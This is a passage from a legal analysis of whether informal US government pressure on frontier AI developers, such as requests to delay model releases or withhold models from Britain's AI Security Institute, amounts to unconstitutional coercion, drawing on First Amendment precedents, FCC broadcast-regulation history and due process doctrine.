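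The Supreme Court reversed 6–3 because the plaintiffs lacked standing. Justice Amy Coney Barrett wrote that they had to link a particular official's pressure on a particular platform to a later restriction on their own speech. The platforms had their own reasons to remove posts and had begun doing so before many of their conversations with officials. The plaintiffs also wanted an order about future conduct, so they had to show that the pressure was likely to harm them again. The healthcare activist Jill Hines had the best evidence of any plaintiff, but the intense communications of 2021 had largely subsided by the time she sued in 2022.

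The Supreme Court therefore did not decide in *Murthy* whether the officials had coerced anyone. In a dissent quoted by the National Constitution Center, Justice Samuel Alito wrote that the White House's campaign against Facebook had "all the hallmarks of coercion."

### How courts tell a threat from a request

Appeals courts generally consider four factors, which Sotomayor accepted in *Vullo* as a useful guide:

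- The official's tone and choice of words. The Rhode Island commission wrote its notices almost as orders. A polite letter is less likely to be coercive, but courts read it alongside whatever else the official has said.
- The official's regulatory authority. Sotomayor observed that a local group would react differently to a stern letter from a federal prosecutor than to one from an out-of-state school board. Direct authority isn't essential, since the commission could only recommend prosecutions.
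- Whether the recipient perceived a threat. The chairman of Lockton, an insurance firm, allegedly made a distraught call to the NRA to say it was cutting ties so as not to lose its license in New York.
- Whether the official referred to adverse consequences. The Second Circuit called this perhaps the most important factor. The reference can be implicit, as in Vullo's alleged offer to ignore other violations.

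No single factor is decisive. The Second Circuit first ruled for Vullo partly because her letters were even-handed in tone, but the Supreme Court said the lower court should have read them in light of her private meeting with Lloyd's. Justice Neil Gorsuch, who joined the opinion, warned that splitting the analysis into parts had probably contributed to the Second Circuit's mistake. The Congressional Research Service's *Government Coercion of Private Speech* (2024) says courts have to draw fine lines between convincing and coercing. Companies and officials therefore often can't know in advance where those lines will fall.

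### What is wrong with informal pressure

Law professor Derek Bambauer argued in *Against Jawboning* (2015) that officials increasingly regulate the internet through threats at or beyond the edge of their authority. Online companies are easy targets because they carry other people's speech and lose little by dropping some of it. Bambauer puts great weight on whether officials could lawfully order what they are asking for. A tax inspector who asks for records before getting a court order is using a power that Congress granted, while an official who demands the removal of lawful speech has no such power.

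Genevieve Lakier, a law professor at the University of Chicago, puts more weight on procedure. In *Informal Government Coercion and the Problem of "Jawboning"* (2021), she describes informal pressure as a way for officials to avoid the safeguards that apply to formal action. Brennan made a similar complaint in 1963. Even an official who could probably win in court should have to go there, so that the speaker can answer the accusation before a neutral judge.

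Both objections apply to the review of frontier models, but they call for different remedies. If Congress gave an agency power to delay dangerous models, Bambauer's objection would be much weaker. Lakier's would still apply if the agency exercised that power by phone, without giving reasons or allowing an appeal.

Defenders of informal contacts reply that officials must be free to speak and warn. After *Murthy*, Nora Benavidez of Free Press, a media advocacy group, said the government should sometimes be encouraged to give companies facts about foreign interference, national security and violence. EPIC's *SCOTUS Finds No Standing for Plaintiffs in Murthy v. Missouri* (2024) noted that the decision left officials free to resume sharing such information with platforms. AI developers need it at least as much. For example, the NSA may know that a hostile state is attacking a certain kind of industrial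 equipment, and a developer whose model is good at breaking into that equipment would want to know. If courts treated every warning from a powerful agency as a threat, officials might stop giving them.

This is a strong argument for sharing facts, including alarming ones, and for recommending precautions. It is a much weaker argument for holding a product back until officials approve the customers, because officials can warn a company without controlling what it does next.

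### Whether a model is speech

Even a clear threat does not violate the First Amendment unless it affects protected speech. OpenAI could not object on free speech grounds if officials pressured it to move a data center. To challenge pressure over a model on those grounds, it would have to argue that releasing the model, or letting the public use it, is expression.

In the 1990s the government required a license to export encryption software, and it treated posting the software on the internet as an export. Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, wanted to publish the source code of an encryption program called Snuffle. In 1999 a panel of the Ninth Circuit ruled that the code was expression, because programmers use source code to explain ideas precisely to one another. It held that the licensing system was a prior restraint, a restriction that stops speech before it happens, and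 that it was unconstitutional because officials had almost unlimited discretion to refuse a license and applicants could not get prompt review by a judge. The full court withdrew the opinion to rehear the case, but the government loosened its rules and the rehearing never took place, so the opinion is not precedent.

The Sixth Circuit reached a similar conclusion about code in *Junger v. Daley* (2000), which is still good law in that circuit. Peter Junger, a law professor, wanted to post encryption programs for a course on computers and the law. The court held that the First Amendment protects source code because it is a means of exchanging ideas about programming. But code also makes a computer do things, and the court said the government has more freedom to regulate what code does than what it expresses. National security might justify a restriction, but the government would have to show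 that the danger was real. The court did not decide whether the export rules passed this test.

A model's weights only partly resemble Snuffle. A programmer can read Snuffle and learn how the cipher works, but nobody can learn much by reading billions of numbers. Researchers do study published weights and exchange ideas about them, so the developer of an open-weight model has a reasonable argument based on *Junger*. The argument hardly helps OpenAI with GPT-5.6, because OpenAI sells the model's answers and never intended to publish its weights.

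The best precedent for treating a model's answers as the developer's own speech is *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), about Florida and Texas laws limiting how large social media companies could remove or rank posts. The Supreme Court sent both cases back for further analysis, but Justice Elena Kagan wrote that a company engages in expression when it selects and arranges other people's posts according to its own standards. A developer can argue that it does something similar when it trains a model to follow written principles about what to say and what to refuse.

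This works fairly well for traits the developer chose deliberately, such as a refusal to insult people, but less well for an answer that no employee foresaw. In her *Moody* concurrence, Barrett asked whether a human being with First Amendment rights has made the expressive choice if a company hands its moderation to an AI tool. In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway, in a Florida case over a teenager's suicide, declined at an early stage to treat the output of Character.AI's chatbot as speech, but she let the company assert its users' right to receive speech. That may be the safer argument for developers, because it doesn't depend on who, if anyone, is speaking when a model answers.

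Even if a court accepts that a model's answers are protected speech, the outcome would depend heavily on why officials wanted to restrict them. In July 2025, Missouri's then attorney general, Andrew Bailey, demanded explanations from Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Meta after a report that chatbots had ranked Trump last among recent presidents on antisemitism. Bailey suggested that such answers might violate consumer protection law. He was pressuring the companies over a political opinion, and courts are extremely suspicious of that kind of pressure. The government has more freedom when it is the customer, and later that month Trump ordered federal agencies to buy only language models that met standards of "ideological neutrality."

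Officials gave a different kind of reason in June 2026, when they worried that GPT-5.6 could help people break into computers. Courts usually judge limits on speech more leniently if the limits are unrelated to the ideas expressed. In January 2025, for example, the Supreme Court upheld the law requiring TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app or lose access to the American market. The Court assumed that the law burdened speech but accepted Congress's concern that China could collect data on American users. The government would rely on that decision in a case about a frontier model, although it would have no act of Congress to support its position.

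Capability and content are sometimes hard to separate. A limit on a model's ability to operate a hacking tool by itself restricts conduct, but a limit on explaining in English how a known flaw works restricts something that security researchers publish every week. The GPT-5.6 preview also kept the whole model from the public, even from people who wanted help with a novel or a legal brief. OpenAI could compare this to Rhode Island's notices, which were meant to protect children but kept books from adults.

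A court would probably find some protected expression in a closed model like GPT-5.6, mostly based on users' right to receive its answers, but still give the government considerable room to act on a documented security risk. No appeals court has settled this question. The NSA's reported request for a pause in cryptography research raises a more familiar free speech problem. A mathematics paper is ordinary scientific writing, so if officials threatened a developer to stop it from publishing one, the developer could challenge the threats without a new legal theory about AI.

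### The GPT-5.6 request

The tone of the request to OpenAI is hard to judge because neither side has published it. Axios and other outlets reported that officials "asked" OpenAI to limit the release, which suggests a milder tone than that of the Rhode Island notices. A mild tone may not rule out coercion, however, since Vullo's alleged offer to Lloyd's did not sound like an order either.

The two White House offices that made the request have no regulatory power over AI developers, but Secretary Lutnick, who had discussed the model with Altman, does. A reasonable company would probably have assumed that the White House and the Commerce Department were working together.

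Some evidence suggests that OpenAI felt pressure. Gold reported for CNN in *White House asks OpenAI to limit its next model release* that OpenAI and the administration both considered the new model "on par" with Mythos, which officials had just forced Anthropic to withdraw. According to *OpenAI Has New AI Models. Here’s Why You Can’t Use Them*, OpenAI's executives told reporters on the day of the preview that the voluntary framework did not exist yet. The article concluded that working with the government on a launch did not seem all that voluntary. OpenAI's public complaint about the process also suggests pressure, though a company can dislike a request without feeling threatened by it.

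The evidence is weakest on adverse consequences. No official is known to have told OpenAI what would happen if it refused. OpenAI could argue that nobody needed to after the June 12 letter. The government would answer that the letter concerned a different company and a specific jailbreak. It could also quote the White House's assurance that the timing and scope of releases were entirely up to the companies (Benzinga, *Trump Administration Seeks Control Over Who Gets OpenAI and Anthropic’s Most Powerful*). That assurance would have helped the government more if an official had given it to OpenAI in writing before the preview. In mid-July, *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* (Constantin, 2026) still reported that the administration was dictating which companies could have new models.

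If OpenAI had sued, a judge might well have let its coercion claim proceed, since at that stage *Vullo* requires only plausible allegations read in context. OpenAI would then have had to show that officials were trying to suppress speech, but everything publicly known suggests that they were worried about cyberattacks. A political motive, such as delaying a model because it criticized the president, would make the case far stronger, but no such motive has come to light. Judge Lin's finding that the Pentagon retaliated against Anthropic would not help OpenAI, because it rested on Anthropic's own public criticism. The government probably did not violate the First Amendment by delaying GPT-5.6, even if it left OpenAI with little real choice.

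### The request about Britain's institute

In September 2026 ONCD asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with Britain's AI Security Institute until the US government had tested them. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) says that Politico first reported the request and a British official confirmed it to Bloomberg. The institute has tested leading developers' models before release, on a voluntary basis, since Britain set it up in 2023.

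Reuters' *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026) reported that the official reason was to make sure American systems were secure before partners received the models. This is a sensible concern if a model can find flaws that American hospitals and banks have not yet repaired. It is less clear why a close ally's testers, who already handled unreleased models, posed much of a risk. A second team may also find dangers the first missed, but the British testers cannot do that before release if they get the model too late.

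Anthropic appears to have complied. Stan reports that the company did not give the British institute Mythos 5.1, and that it announced the model was available only to a set of American organizations and that it was coordinating with the government on wider access. The institute's director, Henry de Zoete, acknowledged that the institute did not have access.

On two of the four factors, this request looks more coercive than the one about GPT-5.6. A senior official told Politico that reviewing models first "has been our policy with every new frontier model." That sounds like a standing rule, which is hard to reconcile with the July assurance that companies decided the timing and scope of their releases. The Commerce Department's power was also more relevant. Giving a foreign agency special access to an unreleased model, perhaps with its safeguards removed, is easier to describe as an export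 than answering a customer's question is. Anthropic had lost two models to export controls three months earlier and would have understood this without a reminder. As with GPT-5.6, though, no explicit threat is known.

The speech claim is weaker. A developer that privately lends a model to government testers is not publishing anything, and ONCD apparently did not object to the model's output. The institute could not easily sue, because the Supreme Court held in 2020 that foreign organizations operating abroad have no First Amendment rights. An American researcher who relies on the institute's findings might claim a right to read them, but ONCD had asked the companies to delay sharing models, not to suppress a report.

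The dispute ended before anyone tested these arguments. *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026), a Reuters account in The Straits Times, cites a Telegraph report, published on October 11, that the administration had reversed its decision. Developers could again give the British early access without going against the government. They could have done so all along if the request had been purely voluntary.

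### Why the developer has the better claim

In *Vullo*, the NRA could name the regulator, the meeting and the company that dropped it afterward. A developer could usually give similar details. OpenAI, for example, knows who called, what they asked for and how the company changed its plans in response. Its position is simpler than the NRA's because officials pressured it directly, not through a business partner.

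A user who sues has to prove what happened between the government and the developer. A business that had to wait for GPT-5.6 would face the same difficulty as the *Murthy* plaintiffs, because OpenAI, like the platforms, had its own reasons for its actions. Altman's statement about the open launch he had planned would help, but the business would still need to show that officials were likely to delay another model it wanted. The quick release of GPT-6.2 Astra suggests that such a delay is unlikely.

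The user's right to receive information does not solve this problem. The plaintiffs in *Murthy* made a similar argument, and the U.S. Supreme Court called it "startlingly broad" because it would let every social media user sue over the censorship of someone else. Listeners need a concrete, specific connection to the speaker. A paying customer with a contract might have one, as Legion claimed to have with Anthropic, but someone merely curious about the new model would not.

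Sperry (2024), in *What Does Murthy v Missouri Mean for Online Speech?*, concluded that backdoor censorship may now be practically impossible to challenge unless the companies themselves sue. The Court raised a similar concern in a footnote to *Bantam Books* in 1963, where Brennan wrote that a distributor who loses a few titles has little reason to go to court, so the publisher, who has more money at stake, must be able to sue. A frontier developer is in effect both publisher and distributor. It has plenty of money at stake in each model, but it also has to deal with the same officials over the next one, and no separate publisher can sue in its place.

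A developer also generally could not recover damages from federal officials. The NRA could seek damages from Vullo because a federal statute allows such suits against state officials. No similar statute covers federal officials, and in 2022 the Supreme Court refused to allow damages claims against them for First Amendment retaliation. That generally leaves a developer with only a court order against future pressure. It has a better chance than a user of showing that the pressure will recur, since it will soon have another model to release.

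### The 2025 order and later rulings

On January 20, 2025, the first day of his second term, Trump signed Executive Order 14149, *Restoring Freedom of Speech and Ending Federal Censorship*, which accused the Biden administration of coercing social media companies. The order forbids federal officials to engage in or facilitate conduct that would "unconstitutionally abridge" the free speech of any American citizen.

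The order gives developers little practical help. It prohibits only what the Constitution already prohibits, so a developer would still have to prove unconstitutional coercion. Under its final section, private parties can't enforce the order in court. It also hasn't kept officials from pressing broadcasters over their programs. A developer could quote it in a meeting with ONCD, but probably to little effect.

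In a March 2026 settlement with the *Murthy* plaintiffs, the new administration agreed that the Surgeon General, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and CISA would not threaten social media companies in order to suppress the plaintiffs' posts. CISA helped design the August framework, but the settlement does not cover AI models.

Trial judges have meanwhile relied on *Vullo* to rule against the administration several times. In May 2025 Judge Beryl Howell struck down Trump's order punishing the law firm Perkins Coie for its clients and causes, partly by requiring federal contractors to disclose any business with the firm. In November 2025 Judge Lin temporarily barred the government from using funding cuts to force changes at the University of California. Faculty groups and unions had brought that suit without the university, and they overcame the standing problem with sworn statements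 from professors about subjects they had stopped teaching or researching out of fear.

The most useful ruling for an AI user came from Chicago in 2026. After federal officials complained, Facebook removed Kassandra Rosado's group for reporting sightings of immigration agents, and Apple removed a small company's app for storing videos of the agents. Judge Jorge Alonso found that the officials had probably coerced Facebook and Apple, and granted a preliminary injunction. Standing was easier to show than in *Murthy* because then-Attorney General Pam Bondi had announced that Facebook acted after the Justice Department contacted it. Officials have been more careful about frontier models, and deny that a release needs their permission.

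## What broadcast regulation shows about pressure without rules

The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) licenses American radio and television stations, but section 326 of the Communications Act of 1934 forbids it to censor them. Its members have still influenced programs, often without issuing an order, because every station eventually needs the commission to renew its license. Lawyers call this "regulation by raised eyebrow" because the regulator only has to show displeasure for companies that depend on it to change what they broadcast. In a 1976 case about early-evening television, a judge obtained the companies' internal memos, which show unusually clearly why they complied with requests they could in principle have refused.

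### How license renewal became a threat

In the 1920s Commerce Secretary Herbert Hoover tried to manage radio under a 1912 law that gave him very little power. In 1926 a federal court held that he could not impose conditions on stations that Congress had not written. The Justice Department agreed, and stations then chose their own frequencies, power and hours and interfered with one another's signals, according to the Federal Judicial Center. Congress responded with the Radio Act of 1927, which created the Federal Radio Commission, the FCC's predecessor. The commission could issue licenses for up to three years and renew them if that served the "public interest, convenience, or necessity." The act also prohibited censorship.

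The commission soon refused to renew a license because of a station's programs. John R. Brinkley, a doctor in Milford, Kansas, used station KFKB to diagnose listeners who had written to him about their symptoms. On April 1, 1930, he prescribed for 44 people he had never met and told 34 of them to buy his own numbered remedies. The druggists who sold these remedies supplied almost three-quarters of the station's income that spring. In *KFKB Broadcasting Ass'n v. Federal Radio Commission* (1931), the D.C. Circuit upheld the refusal and said it was not censorship, because the commission had considered Brinkley's past conduct and had not examined any broadcast "prior to its release."

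Robert Shuler, a minister in Los Angeles, was the next to lose a station, which belonged to his church. A hearing examiner heard ninety witnesses and recommended renewing the license, but the commission refused. It objected that Shuler had attacked the Catholic Church, that his talks were "sensational rather than instructive," and that courts had twice convicted him of trying to obstruct justice through his broadcasts. The D.C. Circuit upheld this decision too, in *Trinity Methodist Church, South v. Federal Radio Com'n* (1932). It reasoned that the First Amendment mainly prevents restraints before publication, so the government could deny a renewal to someone who had used a license to broadcast defamatory and untrue statements.

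The court approved both refusals within two years under the same standard, although Brinkley was a danger to his patients and Shuler lost his station mostly because of what he said about other people. After that, the FCC seldom refused to renew a license because of a station's programs, but station owners knew it could. In *An Economic Theory of Censorship*, the economist Gregory Sidak calls the renewal process "the credible threat" against broadcasters.

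### From a speech to a dropped program

Regulation by raised eyebrow usually begins with a speech or an inquiry. The FCC chairman criticizes a type of program and says that the industry should deal with it before the government has to. A station whose license expires next year asks its lawyer, who advises that the program is not worth the risk of a renewal hearing. An owner who wants to buy another station also has reason to comply, because the FCC must approve the transfer. The National Association of Broadcasters (NAB), the industry's trade group, may then write the chairman's wishes into its voluntary code, so that no station loses viewers by complying alone. Stations drop the programs, and the FCC has issued no order that anyone could appeal.

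The FCC was more open in 1946, when it published a report that broadcasters called the Blue Book. The report compared what stations had promised in their applications with what they actually broadcast. The FCC said that when a station sought renewal, it would consider how much time the station gave to local live programs, unsponsored programs and public issues, and whether it ran too much advertising. Broadcasters denounced this as censorship, but the FCC never refused to renew a license because a station failed these criteria. In 1951 it renewed the license of WBAL, a Baltimore station that the report had criticized, even though rivals had applied for the frequency. Stations at least knew what the FCC wanted, and over time they could see that it would not enforce its criteria.

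In 1971 the FCC notified radio stations that they were responsible for knowing whether the songs they played promoted illegal drugs. Its staff gave broadcasters a list of 22 songs that the Army considered drug-related. Some stations took the notice as a ban, and the FCC then issued a second statement denying this. Yale University's student station sued. In *Yale Broadcasting v. FCC* (1973), the D.C. Circuit accepted the FCC's explanation that it had only reminded stations of their existing duty to know what they broadcast. But Dean Burch, the FCC's chairman, had told Congress that he would probably vote to take the license of a station whose songs promoted hard drugs. Chief Judge David Bazelon wanted the full court to rehear the case, partly because of the pressure stations had felt.

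Burch also disliked call-in shows about sex, which the press called topless radio. He attacked them in a speech to the NAB in March 1973, and many stations dropped the format. The FCC then proposed a $2,000 fine against the Sonderling company for shows on its station near Chicago. Sonderling paid instead of going to court, so two groups representing listeners appealed. In *Illinois Citizens Committee for Broadcasting v. FCC*, the D.C. Circuit upheld the fine but held that Burch's speech was not agency action it could review, although the speech had probably done more than the fine to end the format.

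### The family viewing hour

In June 1974 the House Appropriations Committee told the FCC to report by the end of the year on what it was doing to protect children from violence and obscenity on television, and hinted that it might otherwise punish the agency. The FCC's new chairman, Richard Wiley, doubted that the agency could constitutionally write rules on the subject. In *Writers Guild of America, West, Inc. v. FCC* (1976), Judge Warren Ferguson of the federal trial court in Los Angeles reconstructed what Wiley did instead.

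Wiley's staff recommended "jaw-boning" and suggested that the FCC talk about the public interest instead of the strict legal definition of obscenity, because this would let it reach more programs. They also drafted formal proposals, which Wiley thought were legally risky, but he let the work continue for weeks. The trade press, which network executives read, reported on it.

On October 10 Wiley told broadcasters in Illinois that if self-regulation failed, the government might have to act "whether you like it or whether I like it." On November 7 he met the Washington vice presidents of ABC, CBS and NBC. He proposed on-screen warnings and suggested that programs needing them start after 9 p.m.

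The networks' presidents came to Wiley's office on November 22. NBC and ABC said they already had the problem under control. Arthur Taylor of CBS wanted to do more but feared losing viewers to stations that did nothing. Wiley replied that the FCC could add questions about sex and violence to the license renewal form. David Adams, NBC's vice chairman, described this in a memo as "some not very veiled threats." Five days later Adams advised NBC to commit to family programs early in the evening, since a common approach by the networks was better than "driving the matter to regulatory action." He thought the industry could probably defeat the FCC in the end but wanted to avoid the time and trouble.

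On December 18 The New York Times reported that Wiley might use the prospect of public hearings as leverage. Wiley called NBC's president to say that he had not meant to threaten anyone with hearings, but in the same call he said that an inquiry would follow if the networks did not agree. CBS had been drafting a letter to Wiley about its standards. The first known draft addressed to the NAB's code board instead is dated December 18, the day the Times article appeared. Ferguson inferred that a letter to the NAB looked like self-regulation, while one to Wiley would have looked like surrender.

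All three networks had announced a family hour by January 8, 1975, and the NAB added it to its code in April. Stations were not to show entertainment "inappropriate for viewing by a general family audience" in the first hour of network prime time or the hour before it. The FCC had already told Congress that the plan was a major accomplishment for self-regulation.

### A judgment and its reversal

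Writers, directors and producers sued, but the networks did not. The plaintiffs included the company that made *All in the Family*, which CBS had moved to a later hour. At trial Wiley denied threatening anyone, and Taylor testified that nobody had worried about the FCC. Ferguson relied on the memos instead and found that the networks would not have adopted the policy without Wiley's pressure.

The same caution applies to Sam Altman's friendly account of OpenAI's talks with the government about GPT-5.6. OpenAI's internal messages would be much better evidence, but they are not public.

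Ferguson held that the FCC may offer suggestions, which broadcasters may follow if they independently think them wise, but may not attach threats, however vague. Under his ruling, a threat violates the First Amendment whether or not it changes anyone's mind. He also held that the FCC had violated the APA by negotiating a new policy in private. Nicholas Johnson, a former commissioner who led a citizens' group, had asked to observe the meetings, and Wiley had refused. The FCC argued that Wiley had acted only for himself, but the other commissioners had approved of the campaign in advance and followed its progress. Ferguson therefore treated the campaign as the agency's own action, although the D.C. Circuit had refused to treat Burch's speech that way.

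Ferguson ruled that the networks had also violated the First Amendment by enforcing the government's policy instead of using their own judgment, and that they could owe damages to the producers. Sovereign immunity protected the FCC from paying damages. Ferguson did not order an end to the family hour, since each station could still choose it freely. He also left open whether the FCC could regulate violent programs through a proper rule, supported by evidence that they harmed children.

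In 1979 the Ninth Circuit vacated the judgment in *Writers Guild of America, West, Inc. v. American Broadcasting Co., Inc.* Judge Joseph Sneed agreed that Wiley's methods raised serious constitutional questions, but was less sure than Ferguson that they had caused the policy. The panel sent the claims against the government to the FCC under the doctrine of primary jurisdiction, which lets a court have an expert agency consider a question in its field first. Ferguson had thought it unfair to let the FCC judge accusations against its own chairman. Sneed answered that an agency will respond more openly when asked whether it behaved well than when it must defend itself against an accusation.

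The FCC cleared itself in 1983. By then, the NAB had abandoned its code after an antitrust case about advertising limits. The producers had spent eight years on the dispute, and no appeals court ever decided whether Wiley had broken the law.

Ferguson's legal conclusions are therefore not precedent. The Ninth Circuit deferred to the FCC because Congress had put it in charge of broadcasting. But Congress has given no agency that role for frontier models, so a judge would have less reason to send an AI developer's claim back to one.

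### Jimmy Kimmel and the media mergers

From Ronald Reagan's presidency through Joe Biden's, the FCC mostly left program content alone, apart from indecency, according to an article by Duke law professor Stuart Minor Benjamin excerpted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Journal of Free Speech Law* (2026). Congress also made license renewal less threatening with a 1996 law that, according to Broadcast Law Blog's *License Renewal*, extended license terms to eight years and ended rivals' right to apply for a station's frequency whenever its license came up for renewal.

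Mergers gave the FCC a better opportunity to apply pressure, because a company that wants to close a deal can't easily wait. Skorup and Koopman (2016) quote Harold Furchtgott-Roth, who told Congress in 1999, while he was an FCC commissioner, that the agency used license transfers to obtain things it had no statutory authority to require by rule.

In July 2025 Paramount, which owns CBS, agreed to pay $16 million to settle a lawsuit by President Trump over a CBS interview with Kamala Harris. Later that month the FCC approved Skydance's purchase of Paramount. FCC chairman Brendan Carr denied that the lawsuit affected the review. Before the approval, Skydance promised in writing to appoint an ombudsman to review complaints of bias at CBS and to have no diversity, equity and inclusion programs. The FCC would have had great difficulty defending a rule requiring a news network to appoint such an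 ombudsman.

On a podcast on September 17, 2025, Carr criticized the ABC comedian Jimmy Kimmel for remarks about the killing of the conservative activist Charlie Kirk. He said companies could deal with Kimmel "the easy way or the hard way," and that the FCC would have more work to do if they didn't act. Within hours Nexstar, which owned many ABC affiliates, said it would stop showing Kimmel's program. Nexstar needed the FCC's approval for its $6.2 billion purchase of another station owner, Tegna, but denied that the agency had influenced its decision. ABC suspended Kimmel that evening and brought him back six days later after a public outcry. The FCC had issued no order, so ABC and Kimmel had no agency decision to appeal.

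In April 2026, the FCC acted more formally by ordering ABC's eight stations to apply early to renew their licenses, a day after Trump and his wife called on ABC to fire Kimmel. The licenses had between two and five years left, according to CBS News' *Disney and ABC sue FCC over early license renewals*. Advanced Television's *Broadcasters worry ABC early licence review sets dangerous precedent* (2026) reported that no major broadcaster had received such an order in fifty years. Carr said the order concerned an investigation of diversity programs at Disney, ABC's owner. In a filing with the FCC, Raskin (2026), a Democratic congressman, called the order "coercive leverage against protected speech."

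Disney sued in August, arguing that the FCC had passed over less intrusive ways to investigate (Katz, 2026, *ABC Says FCC Used License Renewals to Retaliate Against Disney*). On November 25 Judge Loren AliKhan temporarily blocked the early reviews. She found that they were retaliation for Kimmel's jokes, comments on the talk show *The View*, and ABC's moderation of a 2024 presidential debate (NPR, 2026, *U.S. Judge rules FCC violated ABC's free speech rights to please Trump*). "This is not a close case," she wrote (quoted in Commander, 2026, *Judge blocks FCC review of ABC licenses as commissioner praises ruling*). She also refused to dismiss the suit (Lindsay, 2026, *Judge Halts ABC Early License Renewal Order*).

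Anna Gomez, the FCC's only Democrat, was too optimistic when she said the ruling showed that the agency was a "paper tiger" whose threats collapse when challenged. The ruling is preliminary, and ABC won it after the FCC had put its demand into an order addressed to eight stations. The podcast remark was much harder to challenge, and unlike the order, it took Kimmel off the air. Nexstar also had a merger to protect, so it would have risked far more by suing than it lost by dropping a comedy show.

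### What takes the place of renewal for AI developers

AI developers have no licenses that expire, and no statute requires officials to consider whether a model serves the public interest. Benjamin stresses, in the abstract in Notice & Comment's *Ad Law Reading Room*, that the FCC has far more authority over broadcasters than the government has over newspapers, cable television or online platforms. The Supreme Court accepted that authority in *Red Lion Broadcasting v. FCC* (1969) largely because there are too few frequencies for everyone who wants one.

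Some critics think the scarcity reasoning is wrong even for broadcasting. ITIF's *Comments to FCC Regarding Statutory Equal Opportunities Requirements* (2026) urges courts to overturn the scarcity cases, and the Federalist Society's *Expression over Radio Waves Is Not Exempt from the First Amendment* calls them fallacious. The reasoning fits AI even less well. Chips and electricity are scarce, but developers buy them from other companies, and one developer's model does not interfere with another's. To the extent that a model's answers are protected speech, officials should therefore have less freedom to pressure OpenAI than to pressure ABC.

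The officials who review AI models may still have as much practical leverage as the FCC had. Wiley got the family hour although he doubted that he could have ordered it. Ferguson noted that the FCC's lawyers neither claimed the power to impose the policy nor admitted that the agency lacked it, and he thought this ambiguity had increased Wiley's leverage. Frontier developers face a similar ambiguity. The White House says they do not need permission, but the head of the export-control bureau has warned those who bypass the review.

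A frontier developer's closest equivalent to a license renewal is the review of its next model. In Wiley's time, a television station had to renew its license with the FCC every three years. OpenAI released three major models between July and November 2026. If officials review each major model, a developer that annoys them may face them again within months. Each review matters less than a renewal did, because a developer can keep selling its older models, while a station without a license had to shut down. Still, a developer could lose customers if its release is delayed by a few weeks when rivals are releasing new models just as often.

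Export controls are more like revoking a license before it expires. The June 12 letter to Anthropic probably affected other developers the way the early renewal cases affected broadcasters, who understood the risk after only a few stations were closed.

The AI industry may also develop an equivalent of the NAB's code. Anthropic promised in June to work toward a shared voluntary standard for the industry. Such a standard could be useful and entirely voluntary, but a developer that has agreed to delay its own models would have the same reason as CBS to want its rivals bound too, and officials could use the standard to obtain what they cannot order. No public evidence shows that they have done so.

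The pressure would continue even if the government stopped making explicit threats. Benjamin points out that a president who publicly berates companies he dislikes may not need to threaten them, because they will already expect to suffer if they defy him. This applies to any company whose business depends on the government's goodwill, whether or not it holds a license.

### Whether security risk justifies more pressure

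Officials have a better reason to worry about a model that can break into hospital computers than Wiley had to worry about early-evening television. Researchers disagreed about how much television violence harmed children, and Ferguson found that nobody could adequately define the family hour. Evaluators can measure whether a model completes a cyberattack in a test, and they can do so without judging anyone's opinions or taste. Section 326 was meant to keep the FCC from making such judgments.

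Security is also a reason to act before release. The D.C. Circuit upheld the refusal to renew Brinkley's license partly because the commission had waited to see what he broadcast. Waiting is more dangerous with an open-weight model, because nobody can recall downloaded copies. The argument for acting early is weaker for a closed model such as GPT-5.6, which OpenAI could switch off if it proved dangerous, though attackers might do serious damage first.

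The danger does not justify every kind of informality. Wiley's campaign took six months, long enough to propose a rule and take public comment. He avoided a rule mainly because he doubted one would survive in court. Officials had much less time before OpenAI's planned launch of GPT-5.6, but they have since had months to explain publicly what they look for and ask Congress for any power they lack.

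The cases of Brinkley and Shuler are a reason not to leave the standard vague. Officials first used their power against a doctor who endangered his patients, but soon used it to silence a preacher who attacked the Catholic Church. Nothing public suggests that the review of frontier models has moved from judging their hacking ability to judging their opinions. But if officials ever delayed a politically unwelcome model that was poor at hacking, only people cleared to see the NSA's threshold could tell that security was not the reason.

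## What process a developer is owed

The Fifth Amendment bars the federal government from depriving anyone, including a company, of "life, liberty, or property, without due process of law." A developer that relies on this clause has to prove only that officials reached their decision unfairly, not that they misjudged its model. It can also make this claim against an export control, where it cannot rely on the APA.

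A court first asks whether the government took away a liberty or property interest that the Constitution protects. If so, the government normally owes the company notice, a chance to answer, and an unbiased decision-maker. If not, it owes the company no process, even if officials behaved badly.

### What a developer owns

A Wisconsin state university declined to renew David Roth's one-year teaching contract and gave no reason. The Supreme Court held in 1972 that Roth had no right to a reason or a hearing, because his contract gave him no "legitimate claim of entitlement" to a job after the first year. Mark and Scher apply this case to an AI licensing law that Congress might pass. They conclude that courts are unlikely to find a protected interest in a model that does not exist yet, although money already spent on it might support a claim. They advise Congress to specify when a developer's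 entitlement begins.

No such law exists, which helps developers in one respect. Roth wanted a job from the government, whereas a developer that has finished training a model already owns it, largely as trade secrets, which the Supreme Court has recognized as property. The developer also needs no license to sell the model. If officials ordered it to keep the model off the market for months, they would take away much of what makes the model worth owning. But the developer's due process claim is weaker before release than after, because it has no users to lose and can usually sell the model later.

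A government request does not deprive a company of anything if the company is free to refuse. OpenAI would therefore have had to prove that the government forced it to limit the release of GPT-5.6 before a judge considered what process the government owed it.

The developer has a stronger claim to process after release. Mark and Scher treat *Bell v. Burson* (1971) as the leading case on licenses. Georgia planned to suspend an uninsured clergyman's driver's license after a child rode her bicycle into his car, unless he put up money for her possible damages. The Supreme Court held that the state first had to give him a hearing on whether he was likely to be at fault, because people come to depend on their licenses to earn a living. Lutnick restricted Fable 5 only three days after it went on sale, but Anthropic was already selling it around the world.

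Signed contracts are the best evidence of a protected interest. In *Ralls Corporation v. Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States* (2014), a wind farm case, the D.C. Circuit cited an old rule that valid contracts are property. If a bank has agreed to pay for a year's use of a model, an order that stops the developer from supplying the model takes away something the developer already had. The bank would have a harder case. In 1980 the Supreme Court held that nursing home residents had no right to a hearing before the government withdrew the home's certification, because the decision affected them only indirectly. Legion, the customer that sued over Fable 5, would have faced the same objection, except perhaps for its Canadian developers, whom the letter covered directly.

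The government's best argument on this point comes from a 1904 case in which the Supreme Court upheld a ban on importing low-quality tea and wrote that nobody has a vested right to trade with foreign nations. Anthropic may therefore have had no protected interest in selling Fable 5 to customers in France. The argument is weaker when a French engineer uses the model in Chicago, because that sale takes place within the United States.

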